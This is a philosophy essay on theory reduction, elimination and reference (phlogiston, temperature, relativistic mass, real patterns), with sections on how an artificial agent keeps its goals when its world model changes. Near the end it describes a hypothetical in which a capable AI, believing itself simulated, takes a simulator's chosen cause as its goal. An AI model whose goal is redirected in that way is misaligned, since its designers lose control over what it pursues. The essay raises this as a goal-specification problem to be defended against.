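Real gases do not quite obey pV = NkT, so nobody can deduce that law from true premises alone. Schaffner proposed a scheme in *Approaches to Reduction* that requires deducing only a corrected version of the old theory, strongly analogous to the original. Endicott recounts in *Reinforcing the Three 'R's* that Schaffner extended the scheme in 1977 to cases where nothing deducible resembles the old theory. In those cases, the new theory only has to yield the experimental results that people had used the old one to explain. For phlogiston, these would include the weight of a calx and the conditions under which a candle goes out.

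In 1979, Paul Churchland added the restriction that the corrected version of the old theory must use only the new theory's vocabulary, which makes it an *image* of the old theory inside the new. Hooker worked with a similar restriction in *Towards a General Theory of Reduction. Part I* (1981).

The gas law shows how this works. One first deduces the image, pV = (2/3)NE, which has no term for temperature. One then matches its terms to those of the old law, with p, V and N standing in for themselves and 2E/3 standing in for kT. Finally, one judges the fit between the two theories by how many of the old theory's central laws have a counterpart and how unrealistic the assumptions behind the deduction were. If the fit is good enough, one may conclude that the temperature of a gas *is* the mean kinetic energy of its molecules, up to a constant factor.

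Endicott (1998), in *Collapse of the New Wave*, quotes Hooker's general formula. If B is the new theory, C the limiting assumptions, O the old theory and O* its image, it amounts to this:

B and C together entail O*, and O* is analogous to O in the right way; therefore B reduces O.

Nagel needed the bridge law as a premise. Here the pairing of terms comes after the deduction and plays no part in it.

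### Heat, mechanics and phlogiston on the scale

*Intertheoretic Reduction* (Churchland and Churchland, 1999) puts temperature at the smooth end of the scale, along with light, which physicists identified with electromagnetic waves.

Classical mechanics fits its successor less closely. Relativity yields close counterparts of Newton's laws only on the false assumption that everything moves much more slowly than light, and even these counterparts attribute different properties to bodies. In Newton's theory a rod simply has a length, whereas in relativity its length is relative to a frame of reference. A metre rod that flies past at half the speed of light, for example, measures 87 centimetres. The old ontology therefore survives in a modified form.

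Phlogiston is at the far end. Lavoisier's theory contains nothing that leaves a metal when it turns to calx, so one can't build an image of phlogiston in it. Churchland and Churchland put caloric there too, along with the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy and the four humours of medieval medicine.

The view's supporters don't always agree on where a case belongs. Patricia Churchland (1982), in *Mind-brain reduction*, describes classical mechanics as rejected and replaced rather than partly preserved. She puts thermodynamics towards the retention end, but notes that its single concept of entropy has several counterparts in statistical mechanics and is identical to none of them. Bickle (2012), in *Structuralist Contributions*, treats temperature as a case of revision, because it equals a quantity in statistical mechanics only in a mathematical limit that no real gas reaches. In the warm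 room's fifty cubic metres of argon, though, the mean energy of the atoms typically differs from (3/2)kT by only about two parts in a hundred trillion.

### What the view explains

Earlier philosophers had two main accounts of what happens to an old theory. Nagel's followers thought scientists deduce it from the new one, while Paul Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn stressed revolutions in which scientists discard it. Each account fits some cases well. This view treats them as the two ends of a continuous scale, so the many theories that survive in part no longer look like anomalies. It also explains why a false theory could work for so long, because the theory agrees with its image in the cases people had tested.

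The view also has the advantage of needing no theory of meaning. If reduction required a claim that temperature is mean kinetic energy, we would first have to settle what "temperature" means or refers to. Paul Churchland instead has us compare the theories first, and a smooth reduction then justifies the claim of identity. This would also suit an artificial agent, which could compare the equations of its two models without a philosophy of language.

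Endicott doubts that the restriction to the new theory's vocabulary can be kept. Molecular biologists arrived at the cistron by looking for whatever played the role of Mendel's gene, so the old theory helped to form the concept that is supposed to be its image. Similarly, the agent in the warm room can define infinitely many functions of the atoms' positions and velocities, and it picks out T(s) because it already has the concept of temperature. Dropping the restriction would leave Schaffner's original version, which keeps the scale and still allows a true theory to reduce a false one.

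### How much similarity is enough

Bickle, who supports the view, concedes that neither Schaffner nor Hooker managed to say what the analogy between a theory and its image is. Hooker called his own account "very programmatic and as yet lacking in deep yet simple insight".

Nobody has chosen a cut-off, and two theories can also be alike in one respect and unlike in another, as with mass. For Newton, all observers assign a body the same mass, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts. Relativity has two candidates for the successor. Rest mass is the same for all observers, but the rest masses of the parts don't sum to that of the whole, as the argon in the warm room showed. The quantity γm does sum this way for bodies that don't interact, but its value depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. Patricia Churchland's argument that classical mass does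 not exist relies on treating relativistic mass as a relation between a body and a frame of reference. That is true of γm but not of rest mass, which is what physicists now usually call mass.

Caloric raises a similar problem. Most of the laws that physicists found with its help have close counterparts in modern physics, so the caloric theory would do rather well if we counted laws, yet physicists dropped the idea of a heat fluid. Paul Churchland's version of the test can allow for this because it looks for counterparts of the old theory's *central* principles, and one of these, that nothing creates or destroys heat, is false. But then someone has to decide which principles are central, so the amount of similarity no longer settles the matter alone.

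Bickle tried to make the comparison exact by treating each theory as a set of mathematical structures. Schaffner had already seen that sameness of structure is not enough. Take the equation

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x².

The same equation describes heat spreading along a rod if u is temperature, and dye spreading through still water if u is the dye's concentration. The match is perfect, but temperature is not dye concentration. Bickle therefore required links between the things the two theories are about. *Post-Structuralist Angst* (Endicott 2001) explains how these links determine a case's place on the scale: identity between the linked things indicates a smooth reduction, partial identity a revision, and no identity a replacement. This requirement excludes the dye case, but it gives up much of what made the view attractive, because we were supposed to learn from the fit which things are identical,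 and now we have to know that before we can measure the fit.

Patricia Churchland accepts that there are no useful formal criteria. She thinks that habit, the risk of confusion and even seeking grants affect whether scientists say they have kept an old concept or replaced it. In her view this matters little, because the important question is whether the new theory is better. That is a fair reply for a scientist choosing between theories, but it doesn't help an agent that has already accepted the better theory and needs to know whether its instruction still applies to anything. De Blanc's paper gives such agents a numerical measure of fit, but the measure alone doesn't determine when the fit is too poor.

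### Theories that fit badly but remain useful

Endicott's main objection concerns theories, such as economics, that physics can neither reduce nor replace. A payment may be a coin changing hands, a signature on a cheque or a change in a bank's computer, and the same movement of a coin may be a payment, a gift or part of a conjuring trick. No physical kind corresponds to payments, so nothing we can deduce from physics looks much like economics. If low similarity justifies replacement, we ought to replace economics with physics, which would be absurd.

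He proposes a middle region of the scale, which he calls *reception*. Philosophers distinguish a *type*, such as payment in general, from its *tokens*, the particular payments that people make. Each token payment may be identical to some physical event even though the type matches no physical type. In such cases we keep the higher-level theory and identify each token with a physical event. Phlogiston doesn't qualify for reception either, because there are no samples of it to identify with anything.

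Churchland and Churchland do recognise that some theories resist reduction. From 1864 to 1905 many physicists expected to derive Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism from the mechanics of an aether filling all space. Einstein's relativity then ruled out such an aether, and Maxwell's theory was kept without being reduced to mechanics. But that reduction failed because the aether theory was wrong, whereas physics is not at fault when economics fails to reduce to it.

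Bickle's answer is more promising. In his account, many different structures in the new theory can correspond to a single one in the old, so a concept can reduce even if different systems realise it in different ways. The example of temperature supports him, because the definition in terms of entropy covers systems that no single formula for kinetic energy does. Nobody has found anything comparable for payments, so Endicott's objection still holds there. Endicott admits that his own proposal has a difficulty too, since physics may not single out anything that corresponds to a token such as a country's labour force.

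### Whether the scale leads to elimination

Bickle expects everyday psychology, with its beliefs and desires, to fall near the middle of the scale, where neuroscience revises it but does not eliminate it. Wright (2000), in *Eliminativist Undercurrents in the New Wave Model of Psychoneural Reduction*, argues that the view still tends towards elimination.

He argues in part that reduction and elimination are different in kind. Reducing light to electromagnetic waves implies that light exists, while eliminating phlogiston implies that phlogiston doesn't. However rough a reduction is, it doesn't show that there was nothing to reduce. Endicott had made the same complaint about the phrase "bumpy reduction", which he compared to calling a divorce a bumpy marriage.

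The wording is easy to fix. Hooker used "reduction" only for cases near the retention end of the scale, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether replacement counts as reduction is a choice of terminology. A continuous scale can support a yes-or-no verdict if it has a cut-off, as when a doctor diagnoses a fever from a patient's temperature, but the scale of fit has no cut-off.

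Wright also argues that concepts will drift towards the replacement end. If the lower-level theory supplies all the corrections, and neuroscience keeps improving while everyday psychology stays the same, the gap between them will grow. But this happens only if the older theory doesn't change, and Patricia Churchland points out that classical and molecular genetics have each prompted corrections in the other. Temperature moved away from the replacement end, because physicists found a definition that fits more systems than the original bridge law did. Wright replies that the restriction on vocabulary leaves no room for influence from the higher-level theory. That is another reason to drop the restriction, which would make his prediction of drift much weaker.

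### Competing theories and different levels

McCauley (1986), in *Intertheoretic Relations and the Future of Psychology*, accepts that theories can match to any degree, but denies that a poor match always calls for elimination. Following the philosopher William Wimsatt, he separates successive theories at one level from theories that describe the same systems at different levels. This is close to the distinction between horizontal and vertical reduction. Either kind of pair can match well or poorly, which gives four cases.

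| | Close match | Poor match |
|---|---|---|
| Successive theories at one level | The new theory corrects the old one, which stays useful for calculation | Scientists replace the old theory and drop its ontology |
| Theories at different levels | Each theory constrains the other, and the lower one can do part of the upper one's work | Scientists keep both theories, and the upper one is especially hard to replace |

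Theories at the same level give rival accounts of the same phenomena, so scientists can't accept both for long. Even when each new theory closely matches the one before it, the changes can add up to the elimination of an old concept. Mechanics changed in stages from the late Middle Ages to Newton, and by the end scientists had dropped the idea that bodies have natural motions.

Between levels, a poor match has the opposite effect. If we can't translate an upper-level theory into the lower-level one, the upper-level theory is the only practical way to handle the regularities it describes. Even a good translation may be no use for calculation. A complete description of the atoms in the warm room would contain about 7.5 × 10²⁷ numbers, while the gas law needs only a few. In a later paper, *Explanatory Pluralism and the Co-Evolution of Theories in Science*, McCauley adds that the errors are different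 too. A superseded theory is wrong, if only slightly, whereas an upper-level theory may be exactly right in some cases and go wrong in others only because it leaves out detail.

McCauley claims that scientists have never eliminated a theory because it fit badly with a theory at another level. The later paper limits this claim to large-scale eliminations in established sciences, since it can be hard to tell which level a theory belongs to in a young science. He explains the pattern partly by arguing that a whole science could be at risk if it lost its main theory. This explanation weakens the evidence a little, because a discipline with its own journals and university departments may keep a theory for reasons other than its merits.

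The vital spirit of early biology, which Churchland and Churchland list among the eliminated entities, was supposed to explain what makes matter alive. Chemists did much to discredit it, but they were offering a rival answer to the same question, so the case is only an apparent exception. Caloric was also a theory of what heat consists of, so it competed with molecular motion. The mixing calculations involved no claim about what heat consists of, and they survived. A single theory can therefore contain claims at two levels and lose only those that have a rival.

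### What this means for an agent that learns a lower-level theory

For the agent in the warm room, then, difficulty translating "warm" into particle physics is not evidence that nothing is warm. The particle model competes with the old one only if the two disagree about something the old one predicts, such as how fast the room cools with the window open. Until they disagree, the agent should keep both models and go on using the old one to interpret its instruction.

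An AI should revise or drop a concept when it finds a better answer to the question the concept was used to answer. An AI told to keep a fixed amount of heat in a tank of water, for example, would have to reinterpret the instruction, because water does not contain a definite amount of heat. That correction came from experiments on heat itself, such as Joule's, and did not depend on knowing about molecules.

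McCauley draws the same lesson for psychology. He expects scientists to replace much of our everyday understanding of the mind eventually, but thinks the replacement will come from experimental psychology, not neuroscience. If he is right, an agent whose goal is to give people what they want would have little reason to abandon the concept of wanting just because it had learned how neurons work, but it might have reason to do so if it learned a better psychological theory of why people act as they do.

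## The view that successful reference decides

Bickle could measure the fit between two theories only after settling which things in one are identical to things in the other. Other philosophers decide whether to keep a concept solely by *reference*, the relation between a term and the thing in the world that it picks out. On this view, we keep "temperature" if it picked out something real all along, however much we have to correct our beliefs about it, and we drop "phlogiston" if it picked out nothing. Ludwig (2013), in *Hysteria, race, and phlogiston*, makes failed reference part of what he calls the "phlogiston model" of elimination, which he thinks many writers take for granted.

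To apply the test, we need to know how a term comes to refer. Nobody can point at phlogiston or an electron, and philosophers disagree about what else determines what, if anything, such terms refer to.

### Lewis's definition by role

The philosopher David Lewis held that a theory's new terms name whatever plays the roles the theory describes. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, he compares a theory to a detective's story about three people called X, Y and Z. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

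Lewis had already put the idea as a formula in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). Write the theory as one long sentence, replace its new term with a variable x, and call the result T[x]. The term then means

the y such that, for every x, T[x] if and only if x = y,

or in plain words, the one thing of which the theory is true. For a theory with several new terms, a list of variables takes the place of x. All the other words keep the meanings they had before. If the theory is true of nothing, or of more than one thing, the term names nothing.

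On this view, we can derive some of Nagel's bridge laws instead of adding them as conventions or separate hypotheses. Suppose "the temperature of a gas" means whatever quantity T satisfies pV = NkT. Mechanics gives pV = (2/3)NE, where E is the mean kinetic energy per molecule, so 2E/3k satisfies the equation. If no other quantity does, the bridge law T = 2E/3k follows from the kinetic theory and the definition.

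Lewis wrote that phlogiston theory "comes nowhere near being realized", so "phlogiston" names nothing. He said "nowhere near" because he allowed a term to name the thing that comes closest to fitting its theory, as long as it comes close enough. Most terms need this allowance. For example, early experimenters took an electron to have an exact position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics denies. Their word "electron" would have named nothing if a term could name only something that fit its theory exactly.

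Lewis did not say how closely something must fit a theory's description for the theory's term to refer to it, and phlogiston may be a harder case than he thought. The electrons that a metal gives up to oxygen do much of what phlogiston was supposed to do. But Stahl also thought that a calx is a metal minus its phlogiston, whereas a calx still contains every electron the metal had, now held by the oxygen. Whether "phlogiston" refers to these electrons depends on how much weight that claim carries. Ladyman (2011) concludes in *Structural realism versus standard scientific realism* that we can regard some central terms of phlogiston theory as referring.

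Lewis also left open which version of a theory defines its terms. If the latest version does, every correction changes what the terms mean, and two physicists who disagree about the value of a constant are using different concepts. If the original version does, and terms can refer to things that only nearly fit it, a historian may know better than a physicist what "electron" means. Lewis thought either answer could be defended despite its drawbacks, but he hoped for something in between.

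### The causal theory

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that a term can refer to something even if nearly everything people believe about it is false. In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), Putnam imagined a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different composition. In 1750 nobody on Earth or on that planet could have told the liquids apart, and both populations would have described "water" in the same way. Yet Putnam held that each population's word referred to its own liquid. In his account, someone introduces a word in the presence of a sample, meaning "stuff of this kind", and other speakers learn it from them.

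Nobody can point to a sample of an unobservable thing, so whoever introduces a term for one has to mean "whatever causes these effects". Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, sets out the usual objection that hardly any such term could then fail to refer, since almost any effect has some cause. If "phlogiston" meant whatever causes combustion, it referred to oxygen, and phlogiston exists after all. By the same reasoning, "caloric" referred to the motion of molecules.

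Hao adapts an example from the philosopher Berent Enç to show what is missing. A gardener called Smith finds his lettuces destroyed and gives the name Snowwhite to whatever did it. The next morning his teacup is broken. Unless he has learned something about Snowwhite, perhaps from toothmarks or footprints, he has no reason to think that Snowwhite did or didn't break the teacup.

Putnam did not want every term to refer. He proposed that we give past scientists the benefit of the doubt when they would have accepted a reasonable correction to their description. Niels Bohr's early description of the electron was wrong, but he later corrected it, so his word "electron" referred. Turning "phlogiston" into a word for oxygen would take an unreasonable correction. As Hao points out, Putnam gives no rule for deciding which corrections are reasonable, so his account has the same gap as Lewis's.

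If a term refers only to something that fits its description exactly, almost every term of past science refers to nothing, and we should expect the same of our own terms. If any cause counts as a term's referent, almost every term refers. Under either standard, the test fails in its purpose of separating "electron" from "phlogiston".

### Theories that mix description and cause

Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, argues that only a mixture of the two theories can explain why some theoretical terms fail. The best-known mixture is by the Greek philosopher Stathis Psillos. In Hao's statement of the 2012 version, a term t introduced to explain some phenomena φ refers to x if and only if

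x causes φ, and D(x),

where D describes how x is supposed to cause them. For phlogiston, φ includes burning and calcination, and D says that the burning body contains x and gives it off. Oxygen satisfies the causal half but not D, because it enters the metal from the air. So "phlogiston" fails, and it fails for the reason a chemist would give.

It is hard to decide how much to put into D. If D has too much detail, nothing satisfies it, and if it has too little, we are back to "whatever causes this". Psillos trusts scientists to choose sensibly, but those who first studied electrons included exact positions in their description, and later physicists had to drop them.

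Rivat (2025) argues in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer* that Psillos makes reference too easy for some terms and too hard for others. Psillos holds that "luminiferous ether", the nineteenth-century name for the medium that carries light, referred to the electromagnetic field, because both carry waves at a finite speed and store energy. But Maxwell's ether was a mechanical system made of fine particles, and the field is not. For "gravity", Psillos makes reference too hard. Newton's force acts instantly at any distance, while in general relativity gravitational effects take time to travel. Yet near the earth, we still seem justified in saying that Newton's term picks out a real relation between massive bodies.

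Rivat's remedy is to count only descriptions that apply within the range where the theory makes accurate predictions. Around 1910, Ernest Rutherford's group fired charged particles at metal foil, and the scattering showed that an atom has a small, heavy, charged centre. The particles had too little energy to probe the inside of that centre. "Nucleus" therefore referred to a compact lump of charge, and it didn't matter that Rutherford's model treated the lump as a point. Phlogiston chemists had good evidence that burning involves an exchange of something, so a word that meant only that would have referred. They had no such evidence that the something leaves the burning body.

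Hao instead includes the experimental conditions in D. In a cloud chamber, which shows electrons' tracks as lines of droplets, electrons behave as if they had exact positions, because the chamber is too coarse to reveal the quantum limits. Anyone who follows the old instructions for building one will still detect electrons. Likewise, Priestley's method of heating mercury calx still produces oxygen, although he was wrong about why candles burn so well in it.

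Scientists can apply both proposals before a better theory arrives, which is an advantage over Cummiskey's test. His test is whether later research successfully develops a rough description, so it is more useful to a historian than to anyone who needs an answer now. But Rivat takes as given which descriptions form the core of a term's meaning, and much of the disagreement over phlogiston is about which descriptions those are.

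### One term, several referents

Kitcher's account, unlike those so far, allows a term to refer in some uses and not in others. When Priestley wrote of breathing "dephlogisticated air", he was referring to the gas he had collected, which was oxygen. When he used the phrase to mean whatever gas is left when phlogiston is removed from air, he referred to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist.

Hao explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan. A guest at a party sees a man with a martini glass and asks, "Who is the man drinking a martini?" The question is about that man even if his glass contains water. Now suppose the chairman of a teetotallers' union asks the same question because he has heard a rumour that someone is drinking a martini. If nobody there is drinking one, his question is about no one. Hao admits that a speaker's intention can be unclear, in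 which case nothing determines what the word referred to.

In *Genes*, Kitcher (1982) defines a term's *reference potential* as the range of ways in which a community's uses of the term can get their reference, and applies the idea to the gene. Before Benzer separated the gene's three roles, a biologist could pick out a gene by any of them and expect to be talking about the same thing each time. Biologists' uses of "gene" referred to real things, but not always to the same things.

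Even asking what the speaker had in mind may not settle what "mass" refers to in Newtonian physics. Relativity offers two candidates. Only relativistic mass (γm) keeps the principle that momentum is mass times velocity, and only rest mass (m) keeps the principle that all observers assign a body the same mass. *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (Field 1973) argues that nothing about how Newtonians used the word makes it refer to one of these quantities rather than the other. "Mass" partially refers to both, in the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

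Field could still say which Newtonian claims were true. He counts a sentence as true if it is true whichever quantity we substitute for "mass", false if it is false for both, and otherwise neither. "The earth has more mass than the moon" is true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "All observers assign a body the same mass" are each neither true nor false. Joining them with "and" gives a false sentence, because neither quantity makes both true. This seems a fair description of what relativity did to Newton's theory, and it shows that a concept can fail to refer to any one thing without being empty.

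### Whether existence should depend on a theory of reference

Mallon, Machery and colleagues (2009), in *Against Arguments from Reference*, think philosophers should stop deciding what exists by appeal to a theory of reference. Their main example is the debate over beliefs. Some philosophers define "belief" by its role in everyday psychology, argue that neuroscience leaves nothing to play that role, and conclude that there are no beliefs. William Lycan, who favours the causal theory of reference, replies that even if much of everyday psychology were false, beliefs would still exist and we would just have been wrong about what they are like. The two sides could agree on all the neuroscience and still disagree about whether beliefs exist.

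Philosophers mostly choose between theories of reference by consulting their intuitions about imaginary cases. In one of Kripke's cases, the logician Kurt Gödel stole his best-known theorem from a man called Schmidt. All John has heard about Gödel is that he proved the theorem. A description theory implies that John is talking about Schmidt when he says "Gödel", but Kripke thought it obvious that John means the thief.

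Mallon and colleagues had put versions of this case, in English, to students in the United States and Hong Kong. Most of the Americans agreed with Kripke, and most of the Hong Kong students chose the person who fitted the description. Each group also had a large minority who gave the other answer, as high as 45 per cent of the Americans on one version. If people's intuitions determine what their own words refer to, one person could truly say "beliefs exist" while another from the same town truly said "beliefs do not exist", and nobody would know whether they disagreed.

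Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson, in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*, reply that the Gödel case matters little to the choice between the two theories and that Kripke's argument depends on it much less than the critics suppose. Machery, Mallon and colleagues answer that most of these objections, and others like them, miss their point. Andow, in *Intuitions, Disagreement and Referential Pluralism*, argues that philosophers can keep using intuitions that vary without accepting that words refer differently for different people. The experiments tested a person's name, so they are at best indirect evidence about "phlogiston" or "diamond". Mallon and colleagues themselves call for separate tests of words for natural kinds.

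An older argument by Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop doesn't depend on surveys. In 1998 they pointed out that "'belief' does not refer" and "there are no beliefs" are different claims, and that getting from one to the other takes a further premise, which they doubted anyone could defend. The premise is false on some theories of reference, even though it seems trivial that "phlogiston" refers if and only if there is phlogiston. On the simple causal theory, "phlogiston" refers to oxygen, but there is still no phlogiston.

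A defender can reply that any acceptable theory of reference must preserve the link. That seems right, but it means that we must know what exists before we can tell whether a theory of reference is acceptable. Philosophers do argue in this order. Ludwig quotes Howard Sankey's argument that the word "phlogiston" cannot have referred to oxygen, because phlogiston does not exist. Lewis and Putnam also assumed that there is no phlogiston and shaped their theories to fit. Chemists had established that with balances, and they needed no theory of reference. Ladyman is willing to say that some phlogiston terms refer, but he also doubts that successful reference is the key to what old theories got right.

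### What each account would tell an agent

An agent carrying out an instruction has to decide what its words refer to. Suppose a householder orders a servant to keep phlogiston out of the sickroom. According to Lewis and Psillos, "phlogiston" refers to nothing, so the servant can't disobey and has no guidance. According to the simple causal theory, phlogiston is oxygen, so the servant should keep oxygen out, which would suffocate the patient. Kitcher would have the servant ask what the householder was trying to refer to. If it was the stale air of closed rooms, in which candles burn low, the servant should open the window. Only Kitcher's approach gets the order right, because it takes into account what the speaker intended as well as the word used.

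An agent could use Field's account to work out where its instruction is clear and where it isn't. Suppose the agent is told to keep the mass of a space probe below one kilogram, and the probe's rest mass is 0.9 kilograms. At the speed of any existing rocket, the probe meets the limit whether "mass" means rest mass or relativistic mass, γm. At half the speed of light, γm is 1.04 kilograms, so whether the probe meets the limit no longer has a definite answer.

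The designer of an artificial agent can also choose in advance how its terms will refer, regardless of ordinary speakers' intuitions about Gödel cases. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* discusses this for an AI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. One of its proposals, which resembles Lewis's, is a program that searches the AI's world model for anything that fits a structural description: units built from six parts of each of three kinds, with each unit bound to four others like it in a tetrahedron. This describes carbon in diamond without naming protons, neutrons or electrons. The program can run again whenever the model changes, but it will find carbon only if the designers guessed well enough how the new model would represent it.

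The other proposal is close to the causal theory. The designers show the AI labelled pictures of diamonds and define "diamond" as whatever caused the pictures. They don't need to know what diamonds are ultimately made of, and the AI can't satisfy the goal by holding a photograph in front of its camera, because the goal concerns the cause, not the picture. But this works only if the AI's model represents causes. If the model is an arbitrary program that only predicts the next camera image, there may be no way to find the cause of a picture inside it. Arbital therefore suggests restricting the AI to models with an explicit causal structure.

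Even then, a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the stone, the lamp and the photographer. The stone is also a gem, a crystal and a lump of carbon, and philosophers call the difficulty of determining which of these is meant the *qua problem*. Further examples, such as pictures of glass, graphite and diamonds under other lamps, would rule out some candidates. Arbital recommends that the AI ask its programmers about the rest instead of pursuing a mixture of them.

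Arbital also describes a stranger problem, which it credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A very capable AI might think it likely that a distant superintelligence is simulating it. The most probable cause of its pictures would then be whatever the superintelligence chose, and that cause would become the AI's goal. Psillos's condition D suggests a partial defence: define a diamond as something that causes the pictures in a particular way, by reflecting light into a lens. An AI that believed its images came straight from a simulator would then conclude that "diamond" referred to nothing. It would lose its goal, but the simulator could not give it a new one this way.

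## The view that continuing explanatory work decides

Robertson and Wilson share Ladyman's doubts about reference and look instead at what an old theory can still explain. They propose that we keep the theory's entities when the theory, reinterpreted as a higher-level description, still gives the best explanation of something. Opticians use light rays to explain how a lens focuses, and engineers use heat to explain how much power a steam engine can deliver, but chemists no longer use phlogiston to explain anything.

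Philosophers usually treat a superseded theory's entities as useful fictions at best. Robertson and Wilson describe a procedure that turns some horizontal reductions (of an older theory to its successor) into vertical ones (of a higher-level theory to a lower-level one). Light rays would then have the same standing as higher-level entities such as viruses.

### Turning an old theory into a higher-level one

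The procedure uses Lewis's idea that a question sorts the possible states of the world into groups, one for each answer. "What is the temperature of this room, to the nearest degree?" puts every arrangement of atoms at about 20 °C into one group and every arrangement at about 21 °C into another. A lower-level theory sorts the same states into much smaller groups. The procedure first restricts the old theory to the cases it handles well, then reinterprets it as the answer to a coarser question, so that it no longer conflicts with its replacement.

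Newton's rule for adding velocities is a simple case. If a passenger on a train with speed v throws a ball forward at speed u′, Newton's theory gives the ball a speed of u′ + v relative to the ground. The relativistic formula is

u = (u′ + v) / (1 + u′v/c²).

If someone on a train moving at 50 metres per second throws a ball forward at 30, Newton's rule gives the ball a speed of 80 metres per second relative to the ground. The relativistic answer is lower by about a trillionth of a metre per second. If both speeds were half the speed of light, Newton's answer would be c and the correct one 0.8c. The first step therefore limits Newton's rule to speeds far below that of light. The second limits its precision, for instance to the nearest millimetre per second. The claim that the ball moves at 80 metres per second is then simply true. Robertson and Wilson need this result because they hold that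 only true claims can explain anything, and Newton's theory clearly explains why a ball missed the goal.

The same steps apply to a gas settling into equilibrium. In the original form of thermodynamics, an isolated gas can approach equilibrium but never leave it. Suppose argon fills the left half of a box, and a small hole leads to the empty right half. Suppose too that 1 per cent of the atoms in each half cross to the other half every second. If n is the share of the atoms on the left, a second later the share is

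0.99n + 0.01(1 − n).

The left half holds about 75 per cent of the atoms after 34 seconds and about 62 per cent after 69. This rule works without any information about single atoms because of what Robertson and Wilson call *meshing*. One can follow every atom for a second and then count, or count first and apply the rule to the count, and the results agree. If s is the full state, F moves it forward by a second, G does the counting and C is the rule for counts, then

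G(F(s)) = C(G(s)).

The equation holds only approximately, and for some states it fails completely. If someone reversed the velocity of every atom after a minute, the atoms would retrace their paths and gather on the left again, even though the reversal itself does not change the count. The restriction step excludes such states, along with the gas's eventual return to its starting state. Within those limits, the coarse rule is the best way to explain how quickly the gas spreads. Physicists have not translated it into a law about single atoms, and their only alternative is to follow all the atoms and then count them anyway.

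### Why phlogiston fails the test

One could apply the two steps to almost any theory. Robertson and Wilson's example is the ancient Greek theory that everything is made of water, which is true if we restrict it to ice cubes. Phlogiston theory is a better candidate. The philosopher Noretta Koertge argued in 1969 that it reduces to the modern theory of oxidation and reduction, and one could keep the word "phlogiston" by using it for an absence of oxygen.

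Robertson and Wilson therefore add a condition. We should reinterpret an old theory in this way only if it then explains at least one relevant thing better than the new theory does. Newtonian mechanics meets this condition because relativity would only complicate the explanation of the missed goal. Phlogiston theory fails because modern chemistry explains burning, calcination and suffocation at least as well. We need phlogiston theory to say how much phlogiston a jar of air contains, but Robertson and Wilson don't count that question because it arises from the theory rather than from observation. They allow that the verdict could change if someone finds a valuable explanation that only the old theory can give.

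One difficulty is that in 1790 only phlogiston theory could explain why metals are alike. Robertson and Wilson mention such lost explanations only in a footnote and assume that these can be accounted for. But their procedure starts from a successful reduction, and in 1790 nobody could recover the old explanation of metals from Lavoisier's theory. Physicists could later recover something like it from the electrons in a metal, but by then the electrons themselves gave the better explanation. So the test still excludes phlogiston, though Chang reaches the opposite verdict.

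### Gliders and real patterns

A related test is whether a higher-level thing is a pattern that helps us describe or predict what happens. The usual example comes from John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each either on or off. At every tick, a cell will be on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stay as it is if exactly two are, and be off otherwise. A *glider* is a group of five cells that changes shape at each tick and regains its first shape after four, one cell further along a diagonal. Robertson and Wilson imagine a community that studies gliders first and only later discovers the rule for cells. Gliders don't appear in the rule, and no cell ever moves, so the community might wonder whether gliders exist.

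Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than a list of every element. Listing every cell of a 100 by 100 grid takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only a glider, 18 bits are enough, 14 for its position and 4 for its direction and current shape. Prediction also takes less computation. After 40 ticks the glider will be ten cells across and ten down from where it started, whereas working this out cell by cell means applying the rule 400,000 times. The shortcut fails if stray cells get in the glider's way, but Dennett thinks the risk is often worth taking.

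Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, turned this into "Dennett's criterion", which says that whether a pattern is real depends on how well theories that include it explain and predict. Tigers count as real under this criterion because zoologists can explain what tigers do far better than anyone could with molecular physics. His earlier paper *Everett and Structure* applies the criterion to *quasi-particles* in physics, which are vibrations shared by all the atoms of a crystal. Physicists can create them, detect them by scattering neutrons off them and sometimes measure their time of flight. Wallace points out that we have no more evidence than this for ordinary particles.

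Ladyman and the philosopher Don Ross require more of a real pattern than a short description. In the version of their criterion quoted in Ladyman and Lorenzetti's *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, a pattern must also support predictions about new cases and let us keep track of something we would otherwise miss. On this view, phlogiston theorists found a real pattern when they grouped burning with calcination, even though phlogiston did not exist.

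### Whether contradictory theories could both be true

Saatsi (2022), in *(In)effective realism?*, objects that this way of deciding what exists counts too many things as real. He is criticizing Matthias Egg, who accepts as real whatever helps a theory explain and predict, provided the theory succeeds within some range. Robertson and Wilson reply because the objection threatens their view too.

Saatsi doesn't object to viruses, which don't conflict with anything in particle physics. But Newton's gravitational force does conflict with general relativity. Suppose someone drops a phone. In Newton's theory, a force accelerates it downward. In general relativity, no force acts on it if we ignore the air, and its accelerometer will read close to zero. Gravity in this theory is like the Coriolis force, which appears in our calculations only because we describe winds and rivers from a rotating planet.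 So in general relativity the gravitational force depends on how we choose to describe the motion, while in Newton's theory it doesn't, and both can't be right.

Robertson and Wilson answer that restricting the old theory removes the parts that would conflict with the new one, and that "gravitational force" refers to different structures at different levels. Ladyman and Lorenzetti instead say that the two theories describe gravity at different energy scales and that what exists is relative to scale. Neither answer quite deals with the phone, because it moves slowly in weak gravity, where Newton's theory is supposed to hold but general relativity also applies.

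The second step of the procedure helps more, as Saatsi's example of simultaneity shows. Suppose two clocks ten kilometres apart strike noon together for someone standing on the ground. For a passenger travelling from one towards the other at 50 metres per second, the strikes are about six trillionths of a second apart. It is true for both people that the clocks struck together to the nearest microsecond, but the claim that they struck together for every possible observer is false, even when restricted to observers on slow trains.

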